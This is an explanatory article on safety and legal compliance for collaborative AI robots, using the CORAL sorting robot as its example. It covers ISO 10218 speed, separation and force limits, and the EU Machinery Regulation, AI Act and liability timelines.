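# Compliance requirements for collaborative AI systems in uncertain, changing environments, and the risks when they are not met

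## What collaborative AI systems are and what is required of them

A collaborative AI system has machine-learned components and works with people in a shared physical space towards a common goal. A typical example is a robot arm that sorts or assembles parts beside a worker. Co-workers expect it to follow the unwritten rules of working together, its engineers must meet technical standards, and its manufacturer must obey the law. Each of these demands is a compliance requirement, and the system's behaviour is acceptable if it meets every requirement that applies in the current situation. These systems run in surroundings that change and that nobody can fully describe beforehand, so a designer who can show that the arm behaved acceptably all last week may still be unsure how it will behave when the lighting fails.

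### A robot that learns to sort

Much of the research on the subject uses one robot arm, CORAL, at the ARENA laboratory of Fraunhofer Italia, an applied research institute in Bolzano. According to the institute's project page, *CORAL*, the arm is meant for flexible sorting of objects on a conveyor belt, and it learns a task by imitating an operator's demonstration, without a programmer.

*Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rimawi, 2025), a doctoral thesis that uses the robot as its test case, describes how the robot sorts objects into red, green and blue boxes. A colour camera above the belt photographs each object as it arrives, and detection software separates the object from the background. A classifier then uses the object's colour histogram (a tally of the colours in the image) to estimate the probability that it belongs in each box. If the highest probability reaches a set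 threshold, the arm places the object by itself. Otherwise, the system prompts the operator to place it. A depth camera tracks the operator's skeleton so that the software can register which box the operator chose, and the classifier uses that choice as a new training example. The classifier starts untrained and learns from one object at a time, which engineers call online learning.

The threshold decides when the arm moves. Rimawi derives its minimum from the number of boxes, n, as 1/n + 0.5 × 10^−(⌊log₁₀ n⌋ + 1), which is about 0.38 for three boxes. A classifier that couldn't tell the colours apart would give each box 0.33, so the arm acts on its own as soon as the estimate leans slightly towards one colour. In *Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems*, Rimawi, Todescato and colleagues (2024) tried other values on the same robot. They settled on 0.40 because at 0.33 two boxes could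 end up with almost the same probability, and at 0.50 the robot took longer to train. This is reasonable for sorting coloured objects, since the operator can step in when the arm picks the wrong box, but the threshold applies only to the choice of box and doesn't account for where the operator's hand is.

The robot is collaborative because it has no separate workspace. The operator and the arm reach for the same objects and boxes, and either can finish the job. For that reason, Rimawi places it at level 4 on a scale of human-robot collaboration that runs from 0 (fully programmed) to 5 (fully autonomous). *CAIS-DMA* (Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues, 2023) also makes learning together with people part of the definition of a collaborative AI system. The wider definition, without this requirement, is more useful for questions of compliance, because a robot that finished its training before it reached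 the factory can also injure someone.

The learned components are mostly used for perception. According to *GResilience* (2023), the robot learns to identify object colour, subtract the background, detect objects and recognise human movement. In Rimawi's list of components, the software that controls the arm relies on the classifier, the depth camera and the skeleton tracker, so poor learning can cause the arm to move unexpectedly. Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2022) raise this concern in *Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*.

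### Social rules, standards and laws

Social rules grow out of how people work together and have no single author. For example, nobody should snatch a part that a colleague is already reaching for, or swing something heavy past a colleague's face. For the sorting robot, such a rule might be that the arm waits while the operator's hand is over the belt. Nobody has written down how long it should wait or how near the hand has to be, and two operators may well disagree. Breaking the rule brings no fine, but the operator will probably stop trusting the arm and start working around it, moving in ways its designers did not plan for.

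Committees of specialists write domain standards. The best-known standards body is ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. Its technical committees draft the texts, and a draft becomes an international standard if at least 75% of the members casting a vote approve it. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010) is the basic standard for machines and gives principles and a method rather than limits. Narrower standards cover either a single matter, such as safety distances, or one type of machine. If the standard for a particular machine deviates from the general ones, it takes precedence. The narrower standards set numerical requirements, including a formula for the safe distance between a robot arm and a person. Departing from a standard does not in itself break the law, but the manufacturer must then show in some other way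 that the machine is safe enough.

Legislatures make laws, and a manufacturer cannot opt out of them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, lists essential health and safety requirements and defines them as "mandatory provisions" on design and construction. Its stated aim is a high level of protection for people's health and safety, which is much less exact than a distance in millimetres. The consequences of a breach are the most definite of the three. Products can be withdrawn from the supply chain or recalled from users, and the regulation has a separate article on penalties.

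One movement of the arm can fall under all three kinds of requirement. Slowing down near a hand is considerate, and it may also maintain a distance set by a standard and may fulfill a legal duty of the manufacturer. The requirements do not always match, though. Some standards for collaborative robots permit light contact between arm and person that many operators would find rude.

### Hazard, risk and assurance

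Most of the terms used to describe danger come from ISO, which defines them more precisely than everyday speech does. Harm means physical injury or damage to health. The standard does not cover damage to property, so a green part in the red box is a nuisance but does not count as harm.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. The moving arm of the sorting robot is one, and so is the gap between gripper and box, where a finger could get caught. Both are hazards even when nobody is in the room. A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard. One begins when the operator leans over the belt while the arm may move, even if the operator walks away unhurt. Writers on collaborative AI often use "dangerous circumstances" to mean roughly this.

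Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A bruise every month and a broken wrist every twenty years are both risks, and the remedies differ. Slowing the arm down makes a blow less severe, whereas better tracking of the operator's hand makes one less probable. Whatever remains after designers and users have taken their protective measures is residual risk. Even a slow arm with padded edges can pinch a finger against a box. (These definitions are from the 2010 edition; a revision exists as a draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025).)

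"Risk" also has a meaning in computer security, and the two are easy to confuse. Rimawi's risk assessment of the sorting robot was a security assessment that rated each component by how critical its confidentiality, integrity and availability are. It included the operator as one of ten components, rated low for confidentiality and medium for integrity and availability. These ratings give an idea of how much the sorting depends on the operator, but they do not measure how badly the arm could injure the operator.

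Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system meets its requirements. Engineers often present this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system meets a stated requirement in a stated environment. For the sorting robot, the requirement might be that the arm stops before it reaches the operator's hand. The evidence could include measured stopping times and tests of the skeleton tracker with different operators, sleeves and gloves. If the stated environment includes normal lighting over the belt, the argument does not cover a lamp failure, though the arm may still stop in time.

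### From changing surroundings to danger

Adigun and colleagues, among them the software engineer Matteo Camilli, whose group has worked on the problem since 2021, connect these terms in an argument of four steps:

1. Collaborative AI systems have to satisfy social rules, the standards of their domain and the law.
2. They operate in environments that are dynamic and uncertain.
3. Strong assurance that their behaviour will be acceptable is therefore hard to give.
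4. Compliance requirements that go unmet create risks of dangerous circumstances.

The chain is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. Anyone can look up standards and laws, so no experiment is needed to show that those requirements exist. Social rules are harder to establish, which is part of the problem.

Rimawi, Todescato and colleagues tested the effect of changing surroundings. They let the robot learn until it sorted mostly by itself, then switched off the lights for the camera over the belt. The share of objects that the robot sorted alone, measured over a moving window of five, fell to zero because the classifier had learned colours in good light and its estimates no longer cleared the threshold. With the operator's help, the robot learned the darker colours and recovered, but the operator had to do the sorting in 44 of the 82 rounds of the disrupted phase. When the experimenters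 turned the lights back on, performance dropped again. Rimawi and colleagues attribute this second drop to the training data, which by then included everything the robot had learned in the dark.

The experiment measured productivity in one run of 208 objects on one laboratory robot. The result is reassuring in one respect, because the work went back to a person when the classifier's confidence fell. A wrong classification made with high confidence would not trigger this handover. Each handover also puts the operator's hand in the space the arm uses, so the dark phase probably increased exposure to the hazard, which the experiment did not count. Whether it also increased risk depends on what the arm does while the operator is sorting, which was not measured either.

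Rimawi later ran four experiments on the real robot and more than 800 in simulation. Darkness was the disturbance in both settings, and the simulations also used manipulated images. The operator followed ISO/TS 15066, a set of safety guidelines for collaborative robots. The results cover speed of recovery, steadiness, dependence on the operator and carbon dioxide emissions, but do not show how often the arm came too close to anyone.

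The other two steps rest mainly on argument. The claim that strong assurance is hard to give is reasonably well supported, because learned components get their behaviour from examples instead of rules that an engineer wrote and can inspect, and because "acceptable" is hard to define. How hard it is, and whether it is too hard for a robot with a simple task in a well-lit cell, remain open questions. For the step from an unmet requirement to danger, Adigun and colleagues point to the shared space, where the machine's hazards can reach people. They describe their work as a vision of a risk-driven assurance process and a report of progress towards it. Such reasoning can show that a breach could lead to a dangerous circumstance, but records from real workplaces are needed to find out how often one does.

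### A compliant robot can still injure someone

Non-compliance does not always create danger. For example, a manufacturer who leaves the CE marking (the maker's sign of conformity with European rules) off a well-built sorting robot breaks the law but endangers nobody. The European Union allows exhibitors to show non-compliant machines at trade fairs if a visible sign states that they do not comply and adequate measures protect people during demonstrations. A breach is dangerous only when the requirement protects people, no other safeguard makes up for the failure, and somebody is within reach.

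Conversely, a compliant system can still injure people. ISO asks for adequate risk reduction, meaning a reduction that is at least in line with legal requirements and takes the current state of the art into account. Some risk remains after that reduction, and it occasionally causes injuries. European lawmakers plainly took this into account. One ground for putting a category of seriously risky machinery under a special assessment procedure is a record of similar serious or fatal accidents connected with residual risks. Eurogip's *Machinery* (2023), a guide to the regulation from a French body for occupational risks, lists separate articles on formal non-compliance and on compliant products that present a risk. The regulation would not need the second article if lawmakers had equated compliance with safety.

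The Machinery Regulation does not cover machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, and a demonstrator like the CORAL sorting robot may well fall under that exception. An identical arm on a factory floor would not. Its manufacturer would have many legal duties that the laboratory does not have, even though the arm would be just as heavy and fast and could hurt an operator in the same way.

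Automated vehicles are a useful comparison because they raise many of the same questions and their failures are better documented publicly than those of collaborative robots. They are a poor model in other respects, because an operator and a robot arm work close together on the same objects all day, while a pedestrian shares only the road with a car. Motor vehicles also have their own European approval rules and are excluded from the Machinery Regulation.

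## Domain standards: limits on distance, speed and force

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, translates the requirement that a robot must not hurt a worker into measurable quantities: the worker's distance from the robot, the arm's speed, and the force it applies if it touches someone. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), is for the robot's manufacturer. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), is for the integrator, the firm that combines the robot with equipment such as a gripper and a conveyor and programs it for a particular job.

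### From collaborative robot to collaborative application

The 2011 edition defined a collaborative robot as a kind of machine. It listed four ways of letting such a robot work near people but gave hardly any detail on how to implement them. ISO added that detail in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which Rimawi's operator followed at the sorting robot. Integrators then had to use two documents for nine years. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the editions chapter by chapter and found that the new Part 2 includes most of the specification.

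ISO has dropped the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that collaboration depends on the application and not on the robot alone, so an integrator can develop, verify and validate a collaborative application but not a collaborative robot. The application comprises the robot, its gripper, the workpieces, the task program and any supporting machinery. To show how much the workpiece matters, ISO contrasts a small but harmful hot metal bolt with a large but harmless box of tissues. An arm that is safe enough beside a worker while carrying the tissues may not be safe enough with the bolt, even on the same path at the same speed.

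The change is sensible, but it fits poorly with robots that learn. The integrator assessed the task program as part of the application. If an operator teaches the CORAL sorting robot to handle glass instead of plastic, the application changes in a way that matters for safety without an engineer modifying it.

### Risk assessment and the binding annexes

The integrator has to assess the risk before using any of the numerical limits. The 2011 edition had its own procedure for this, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the new edition leaves the procedure entirely to ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety.

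Under ISO 12100, the integrator first sets the limits of the machine, such as its purpose, its users and the space it needs. The integrator then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk of each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the integrator reduces the risk and assesses it again. The standard requires the integrator to reduce risk first through safer design, then through guards and protective devices, and finally through warnings and instructions. For the sorting robot, the integrator would round off the gripper's edges before installing a scanner that slows the arm, and would put up a "keep clear" sign last.

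Part 2 adds matters specific to robots. Its list of tasks to consider has grown from 10 to 22 and now includes commissioning, software integration and disposal, but ISO accepts that nobody can list every significant hazard because robot applications vary too much. The standard covers intended use and any misuse the integrator can reasonably foresee. An integrator can foresee a failed lamp over the conveyor much more easily than a combination of glare, a new glove and an unfamiliar object.

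Some annexes to Part 2 are normative, meaning they bind anyone who claims to follow the standard. Others are informative and serve as guidance.

| Annex | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| C | Required performance of safety functions | Normative |
| H | Means of verification and validation | Informative |
| L | Separation distance between robot and person | Normative |
| M | Limits for contact with the body | Informative |
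| N | Validation of applications that allow contact | Informative |

The main text requires the integrator to measure contact forces and pressures, but the table of limits to compare them against, in Annex M, is only informative. An integrator could in principle argue for different limits, though this would be hard in practice because the binding text refers to Annex M and the standard has no other table of limits.

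### How fast the arm may move

Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot and the person apart. Sensors track the person, and the robot slows as the gap closes so that it can always stop in time. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* describes the aim as stopping the robot before an approaching person can touch it. The method does not prevent someone from walking into an arm that has already stopped.

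The speed limit follows from a short calculation with these symbols:

- d is the current distance between robot and person, in metres.
- C is the clearance that must remain when the robot has stopped, in metres.
- v is the robot's speed towards the person, and v_max is the highest speed allowed, in metres per second.
- v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, also in metres per second and positive when the person approaches.
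- T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the sensors register the person until braking begins, in seconds.
- a_s is the robot's deceleration when it brakes, in metres per second squared.

During the reaction time the robot keeps moving at its old speed and covers v·T_r. Braking then takes v/a_s seconds, in which the robot covers another v²/(2a_s). The person walks on throughout and covers v_h·(T_r + v/a_s). The clearance C remains if the distance available is at least the sum of these movements:

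d − C ≥ v·T_r + v²/(2a_s) + v_h·(T_r + v/a_s)

Multiplying by 2a_s and moving everything to one side gives a quadratic inequality in v:

v² + 2(a_s·T_r + v_h)·v + 2a_s·v_h·T_r − 2a_s·(d − C) ≤ 0

The highest permitted speed is the positive root. When the squared bracket under the root is multiplied out, two terms in a_s·v_h·T_r cancel, which leaves:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a_s·T_r)² − 2a_s·(C − d)) − a_s·T_r − v_h

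Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use this limit as the baseline for experiments with a six-jointed industrial arm. They set v_h to 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, a_s to 2.5 m/s², T_r to 0.15 s and C to 0.25 m. These values give the following results:

| Distance d | Highest robot speed | Robot's travel before it stops | Person's travel in that time |
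|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.41 m/s | 0.61 m | 1.14 m |
| 1.50 m | 1.02 m/s | 0.36 m | 0.89 m |
| 1.00 m | 0.56 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.60 m |
| 0.49 m | 0 | 0 | 0.24 m |

The person's walking takes up most of the distance and, at one metre, accounts for four fifths of the movement, so the assumed walking speed strongly affects the allowed speed. If the person were certain to stand still, the same formula would allow 1.60 m/s at one metre instead of 0.56 m/s. Doubling the braking deceleration would allow 0.91 m/s, and halving the reaction time would allow 0.73 m/s.

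The robot must be stationary when the person is C + v_h·T_r = 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49 m away. Only faster sensing, a smaller clearance or a slower person would shorten this distance. Stronger brakes have no effect on it because a stationary robot does not need to brake.

Half a metre is a long distance for a robot that shares boxes with an operator, and with these values the sorting robot's arm would stand still for much of the shift. In a simulated run of 15,000 seconds, Parma and colleagues found that their baseline robot averaged 15% of its planned pace. They attribute this to the assumption that the person keeps walking at constant speed, and have built controllers that also account for the person's acceleration.

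### The standard's own distance formula

ISO/TS 15066 starts from the speeds and calculates the distance that the robot has to keep. The formula, which is now in the binding Annex L, appears in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* as follows:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_p is the protective separation distance. S_h is the person's movement while the robot reacts and stops, S_r the robot's movement during the reaction time, and S_s its movement while braking. In the notation above, S_h = v_h·(T_r + v/a_s), S_r = v·T_r and S_s = v²/(2a_s). C is the distance a person can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor responds. Parma and colleagues use the same letter for a general minimum distance that also includes an allowance for errors in predicting the person's movement, so figures for C from different sources are not directly comparable.

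The last two terms, Z_d and Z_r, are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Z_r is much smaller, and *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives 0.1 mm as a typical value and treats it as negligible. Z_d comes from the laser scanner's low resolution, errors in combining several scans, and simplifying the measured points into small cubes. The integrator adds both terms to C to include them in the speed limit, so every centimetre of uncertainty makes the robot stop a centimetre further away.

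*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* adds that these terms must use the longest time the software can take, not the average, and must allow for hardware faults. A tracker that usually responds in 50 milliseconds but sometimes needs 200 must therefore be treated as taking 200. The paper leaves S_s out of its own calculation because its framework is meant to adapt the robot's speed so that the robot never has to stop. This omission is questionable, since S_s alone comes to 0.40 m in the two-metre example and a person who suddenly changes direction may force an unplanned stop.

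### How hard the arm may press

Power and force limiting allows the arm to touch a person but limits the force and pressure of the contact. This suits the sorting robot better, since the operator and arm work within the same half metre. Hartmann and colleagues expect speed and separation monitoring to remain the better choice for applications needing higher speeds.

The limits depend on whether the body part can move away. In quasi-static contact, the arm clamps a body part in place, such as a finger against the edge of a box. In transient contact, the arm strikes a body part that is free to recoil, and the force lasts only a moment. People tolerate a short blow better than a sustained squeeze of the same force, so the limits for clamping are lower.

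Annex M gives limits for 29 regions of the body, based on the point at which pressure starts to hurt. In ISO/TS 15066, the force limit was 140 newtons (roughly the weight of 14 kilograms) for a clamped hand or finger, 280 newtons for a hand that is free to recoil, and 65 newtons for a clamped face. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition has kept these values. There are separate limits for pressure because the same force does more damage through a sharp corner than through a padded surface. Rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft coverings lower the pressure without slowing the robot.

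For a free impact, the specification turns a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring. The energy of the impact is ½μv², where v is the relative speed. The reduced mass μ equals m_H·m_R/(m_H + m_R), with m_H for the moving mass of the body part and m_R for that of the robot. A spring of stiffness k stores F²/(2k) when a force F compresses it. Setting the two energies equal gives:

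v = F/√(μ·k)

Under the formula, a lighter robot may move faster, but how much faster depends on the body part it could hit. Reducing the robot's moving mass from 20 to 10 kilograms raises the permitted speed against a half-kilogram hand by only about 1%, because the hand is so light that its own mass largely determines the result. Against a 40-kilogram torso, the same reduction raises the permitted speed by about 29%. The calculation does not apply to clamping, where the robot can keep pushing after the first contact.

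The new edition requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the head or face, areas that ISO/TS 15066 emphasized less. A force that is tolerable on a shoulder can injure an eye, and an operator who bends over a conveyor to look at a part brings their face down to the height of the gripper.

The integrator has to confirm the result by measurement. Annex N describes instruments that imitate the body with a spring of known stiffness and a layer of damping material, and explains how to measure the worst cases. Choosing where to measure is hard because an arm can touch a person at many points along its path. Hartmann and colleagues note that integrators pick the critical points from experience. They suggest using simulation to find these points, and expect the extra measuring to raise costs even for simple applications. The choice is harder still for a robot that changes its movements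 as it learns, because the worst cases may change too.

### How rarely a safety function may fail

A speed limit protects people only if the circuit that enforces it works. ISO 10218 therefore sets requirements for safety functions, the parts of the control system whose failure would immediately raise the risk, such as monitored stops and the speed monitoring described above. It expresses these requirements as performance levels, which are grades from a to e defined in ISO 13849-1.

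Level d corresponds to an average probability of dangerous failure of at least one in ten million and less than one in a million per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to work when needed. A single function running continuously would average more than 114 years between such failures. Across a thousand functions that each run 4,000 hours a year, level d allows an average of between 0.4 and 4 dangerous failures annually. Most would injure nobody, because a person would also have to be in the way before anyone noticed the fault.

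The 2011 edition generally required level d. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new Part 1 keeps that level for most robots but accepts level b, which allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, for small ones. To qualify, a robot's moving arm must weigh no more than 10 kilograms, exert no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. This exception is reasonable because 50 newtons is less than the force limit for a clamped face, but a small contact area could still produce too much pressure. For the whole application, Annex C of Part 2 sets minimum levels for individual safety functions.

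Engineers calculate the hourly figure from component failure rates, the amount of duplication in the circuit and the share of faults that the system detects itself. This method works well for relays and processors, but it covers much less of what can go wrong with a camera system, whose software may fail to recognise a crouching worker as a person even when the camera has no fault.

### Machine-learned components

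The table of contents of Part 2 has entries for lasers, cybersecurity and lighting, but none for artificial intelligence or machine learning. Neither term appears in the titles of the standards that ISO lists as binding references. An integrator who uses a learned component therefore has to meet the same requirements as everyone else, without rules written for such components.

How much this matters depends on what the component does. The sorting robot's classifier chooses a box. If conventional safety functions limit the arm's speed and force regardless of that choice, a wrong choice misplaces an object but does not let the arm exceed its limits. The skeleton tracker currently registers which box the operator chose. If an integrator also used it to slow the arm when a hand came near, it would become part of a safety function and would have to reach the required performance level.

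That is difficult for two reasons. First, an hourly rate of one in a million leaves little room for missed detections, and how often a tracker misses someone depends on clothing, posture and light as well as the age of its components. Second, the new edition requires checksums and other safeguards against unauthorised changes to safety settings. These can protect a network once its training has finished. But if the network keeps learning at work, as the robot's classifier does, its parameters are supposed to change, and a checksum can show only that they have changed.

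Specialised standards have begun to fill the gap. In 2022 the International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC TS 61496-4-3, a technical specification for vision-based protective devices. Parma and colleagues credit it with bringing certified people-tracking systems to market. In their test cell, they used a stereo camera to locate 18 points on the operator's body and a radar sensor to check the operator's position independently.

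The main published document on learned components in general is ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), *Functional safety and AI systems*. It is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements that an integrator could claim to meet. The same committee has been working on a specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Neither document sets limits for collaborative robots as specific as a clearance in metres.

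### Homes, hospitals and moving platforms

ISO 10218 applies to industrial environments, meaning workplaces where the public has no access or is not reasonably expected to be present. These include warehouses and laboratories, so the CORAL robot could fall within the standard even if European law exempts it as research equipment.

The standard does not cover homes, medical treatment, personal care or public services. It applies to an arm that sorts parts beside a trained worker, but not to the same arm serving coffee in a station. The distinction is practical, because the standard's operators are working adults whom an employer can train, whereas children and hospital patients may move unpredictably and are often more easily hurt. Another standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots.

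ISO 10218 only partly covers mobile robots. Its definition of an industrial robot includes an arm on a mobile platform, so it applies if the arm pinches a worker's hand, but it does not deal with hazards from the platform's movement, such as running over a foot. For those hazards, the integrator has to consult other standards. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and ISO 26058-1, a standard for other industrial mobile robots, was still a working draft when ISO listed it in June 2026.

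Part 1 also excludes robots manufactured before its publication, as ISO states in the standard's scope. Factories keep robot arms for many years, so machines built to the older rules will work beside people for a long time.

### Robots that fall over when they stop

Humanoid robots pose a more basic problem for these standards, because the methods described above depend on being able to stop the machine. A robot arm bolted to the floor stays upright when its power is cut, but a two-legged robot has to balance continuously and may fall. The formula for separation distance does not account for the length of a robot that falls towards the worker.

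According to the proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial settings. A humanoid robot in a factory therefore has no international safety standard of its own.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) is supposed to supply one. It covers industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, open for comment by members of the technical committee. It deals only with the robot itself. ISO plans a second part on integrating such robots into applications, and that part will probably be the one to address collaboration.

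Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, described the schedule for the ISO humanoid safety standard in ZDNet Korea's February 2026 report *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Work officially began in May 2025, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and publication is due around May 2028. She called this fast for the field. A separate working group has started on data sets for humanoid robots, and she expects its work to advance the discussion of how safe and reliable their AI is.

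Researchers have also been slow to take up the standards that exist. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and fewer with standards. Until ISO 25785-1 appears, a company that puts a balancing robot beside its workers can use the general procedure of ISO 12100 but has to work out for itself how far away the workers should stand.

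## Laws: approval before use, changes afterwards and liability

A manufacturer may depart from a standard such as ISO 10218 but has to obey the law. Suppose a company builds a copy of the CORAL sorting robot to sell to factories in the European Union. The Machinery Regulation governs the robot's design and sale. The AI Act, the EU's general AI law, determines which of the robot's learned components count as high-risk. The Product Liability Directive determines who pays if the robot injures someone. The rules in all three areas change within two years, so the company's duties depend on when it sells the robot.

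| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New liability rules cover products that reach the market after this day |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules start for certain uses, such as evaluating workers |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules start for AI in products, and equivalent requirements for machinery must apply by then |

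### Essential requirements for a shared workspace

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the company may sell the robot only if it meets the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III. The robot has to meet them when a customer installs and maintains it properly and uses it as intended or under conditions the company can reasonably foresee. The requirements describe results, and the manufacturer can mostly choose how to achieve them.

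Several of the regulation's requirements concern people who work close to a machine. The manufacturer has to prevent both dangerous contact with moving parts and psychological stress from interacting with the machine. The measures must suit the situation, whether people only share a space with the machine or interact with it. A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour, the regulation's term for behaviour that can change through learning, must also respond to people appropriately where relevant and let them know what it is about to do. For example, a lamp on the box that a robot arm will reach for next might satisfy part of this requirement, but the requirement gives no figure for how early the lamp should light up.

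CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by the European trade association for agricultural machinery, describes further requirements for such machines. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the machine will behave after the sale, in particular where it moves and what tasks it performs. Software that makes decisions for a safety function must store data on each decision for one year. Annex III also requires the control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. This is probably the most useful requirement for the sorting robot, because it applies regardless of what the classifier learns.

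Lawyers and engineers still disagree about whether the regulation requires physical barriers. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), France argued that it does, and that the planned revision of ISO 12100 conflicts with it by allowing alternatives where fixed or interlocking guards are impractical. Others at the meeting replied that guards should not be the only acceptable solution. A strict reading would cause serious trouble for collaborative robots, because barriers would prevent people from working alongside them. The requirements for shared spaces suggest that lawmakers did not intend this.

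### When an outside body has to assess the robot

Most manufacturers assess their own machinery. They compile technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking. For the categories in Part A of the regulation's Annex I, manufacturers also need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has put forward for this work.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six such categories. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. Another covers separately sold safety components that have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The last covers machines with such a system built in, for which the notified body assesses only that system. The sorting robot's route therefore depends on what its learned components do.

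| Component | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Classifier that chooses a box, while conventional devices limit the arm | The manufacturer |
| Skeleton tracker that keeps learning and slows the arm when a hand comes near | A notified body |
| Conventional scanner, sold separately, that detects people | Its manufacturer, if it fully applies suitable harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |

A notified body can examine the design, and the manufacturer then confirms that every unit matches it. Alternatively, the body can approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or inspect a single unit. Two of the regulation's criteria for putting a category of seriously risky machinery in Part A fit learned safety components well: a lack of harmonised standards, and uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of new technology.

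The wording is less clear about whether "self-evolving" behaviour includes that of a tracker that uses machine learning but finished learning before the sale and never changes again. The Commission's experts are drafting a guide to the regulation with a subgroup on AI, and the guide may settle how authorities read the term. It will not bind the courts, however, and a cautious manufacturer would ask a notified body before selling such a tracker.

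### The AI Act and the special treatment of machinery

An AI system in a product is high-risk under the AI Act if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws the Act lists, or be such a product itself. That law must require an outside body to assess the product. The tracker that keeps learning and slows the arm meets both conditions, while the classifier normally meets neither.

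*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. Software that serves only user assistance, automation or convenience, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts as one, but software whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. The company therefore can't exempt the classifier just by calling it an automation feature. If a wrong choice of box could drive the arm into the operator and nothing else would limit the arm, the classifier is a safety component. It might still escape the high-risk class, because the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment only where the learned system ensures a safety function, and choosing a box is not a safety function. That would be an odd result for a design with so little protection, although the robot would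 also fail the ordinary requirements on moving parts.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, originally due from August 2026, because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. The listed uses include monitoring and evaluating workers, so a factory that used the skeleton tracker to rate its operators' performance could bring the system under the earlier date.

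Lawmakers moved machinery to a section of the AI Act's first annex, so only a few of the Act's articles apply to it directly, including the classification rule and a provision on testing under real-world conditions. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These requirements must reflect the Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring and incident reporting, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

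EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the Machinery Regulation becomes the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an official assessment of the change, finds no immediate new obligations for machinery in general. Manufacturers gain a single set of rules. The protection workers gain depends on the delegated acts, which must be "consistent" with the AI Act but need not copy it.

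A self-learning safety tracker sold in February 2027 falls between these dates. It must already be assessed by a notified body and meet the Machinery Regulation's own requirements for self-evolving behaviour, but the detailed requirements on matters such as training data may come up to eighteen months later.

### Presumption of conformity

A requirement such as "prevent dangerous contact" is hard to test, so European law lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product built to that standard meets the essential requirements it covers. Manufacturers don't have to use the standard, and CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), the European edition of the robot standard, describes itself as one voluntary means of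 conforming.

ISO 10218:2025 now has this status, but only for a short time. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) cited both parts in the Official Journal on 7 September 2026, about nineteen months after ISO published them. *The new standards for industrial robots*, by the consultancy IBF Solutions, explains that the citation had been in doubt because a judgment of the European Court of Justice had raised a copyright question that was still unresolved.

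The Commission cited the standard in a decision under the old Machinery Directive. That decision also repeals the directive's list of standards from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive, so the presumption of conformity under the directive lasts about four and a half months. For the presumption to continue after that, the Commission has to cite the standard again under the regulation. In April 2026 it told its expert group that reviewers had almost finished checking around 670 standards for this purpose and that the first decision to cite standards under the regulation was a priority. The Commission may attach restrictions to a citation where a standard does not cover new requirements, such as those on AI.

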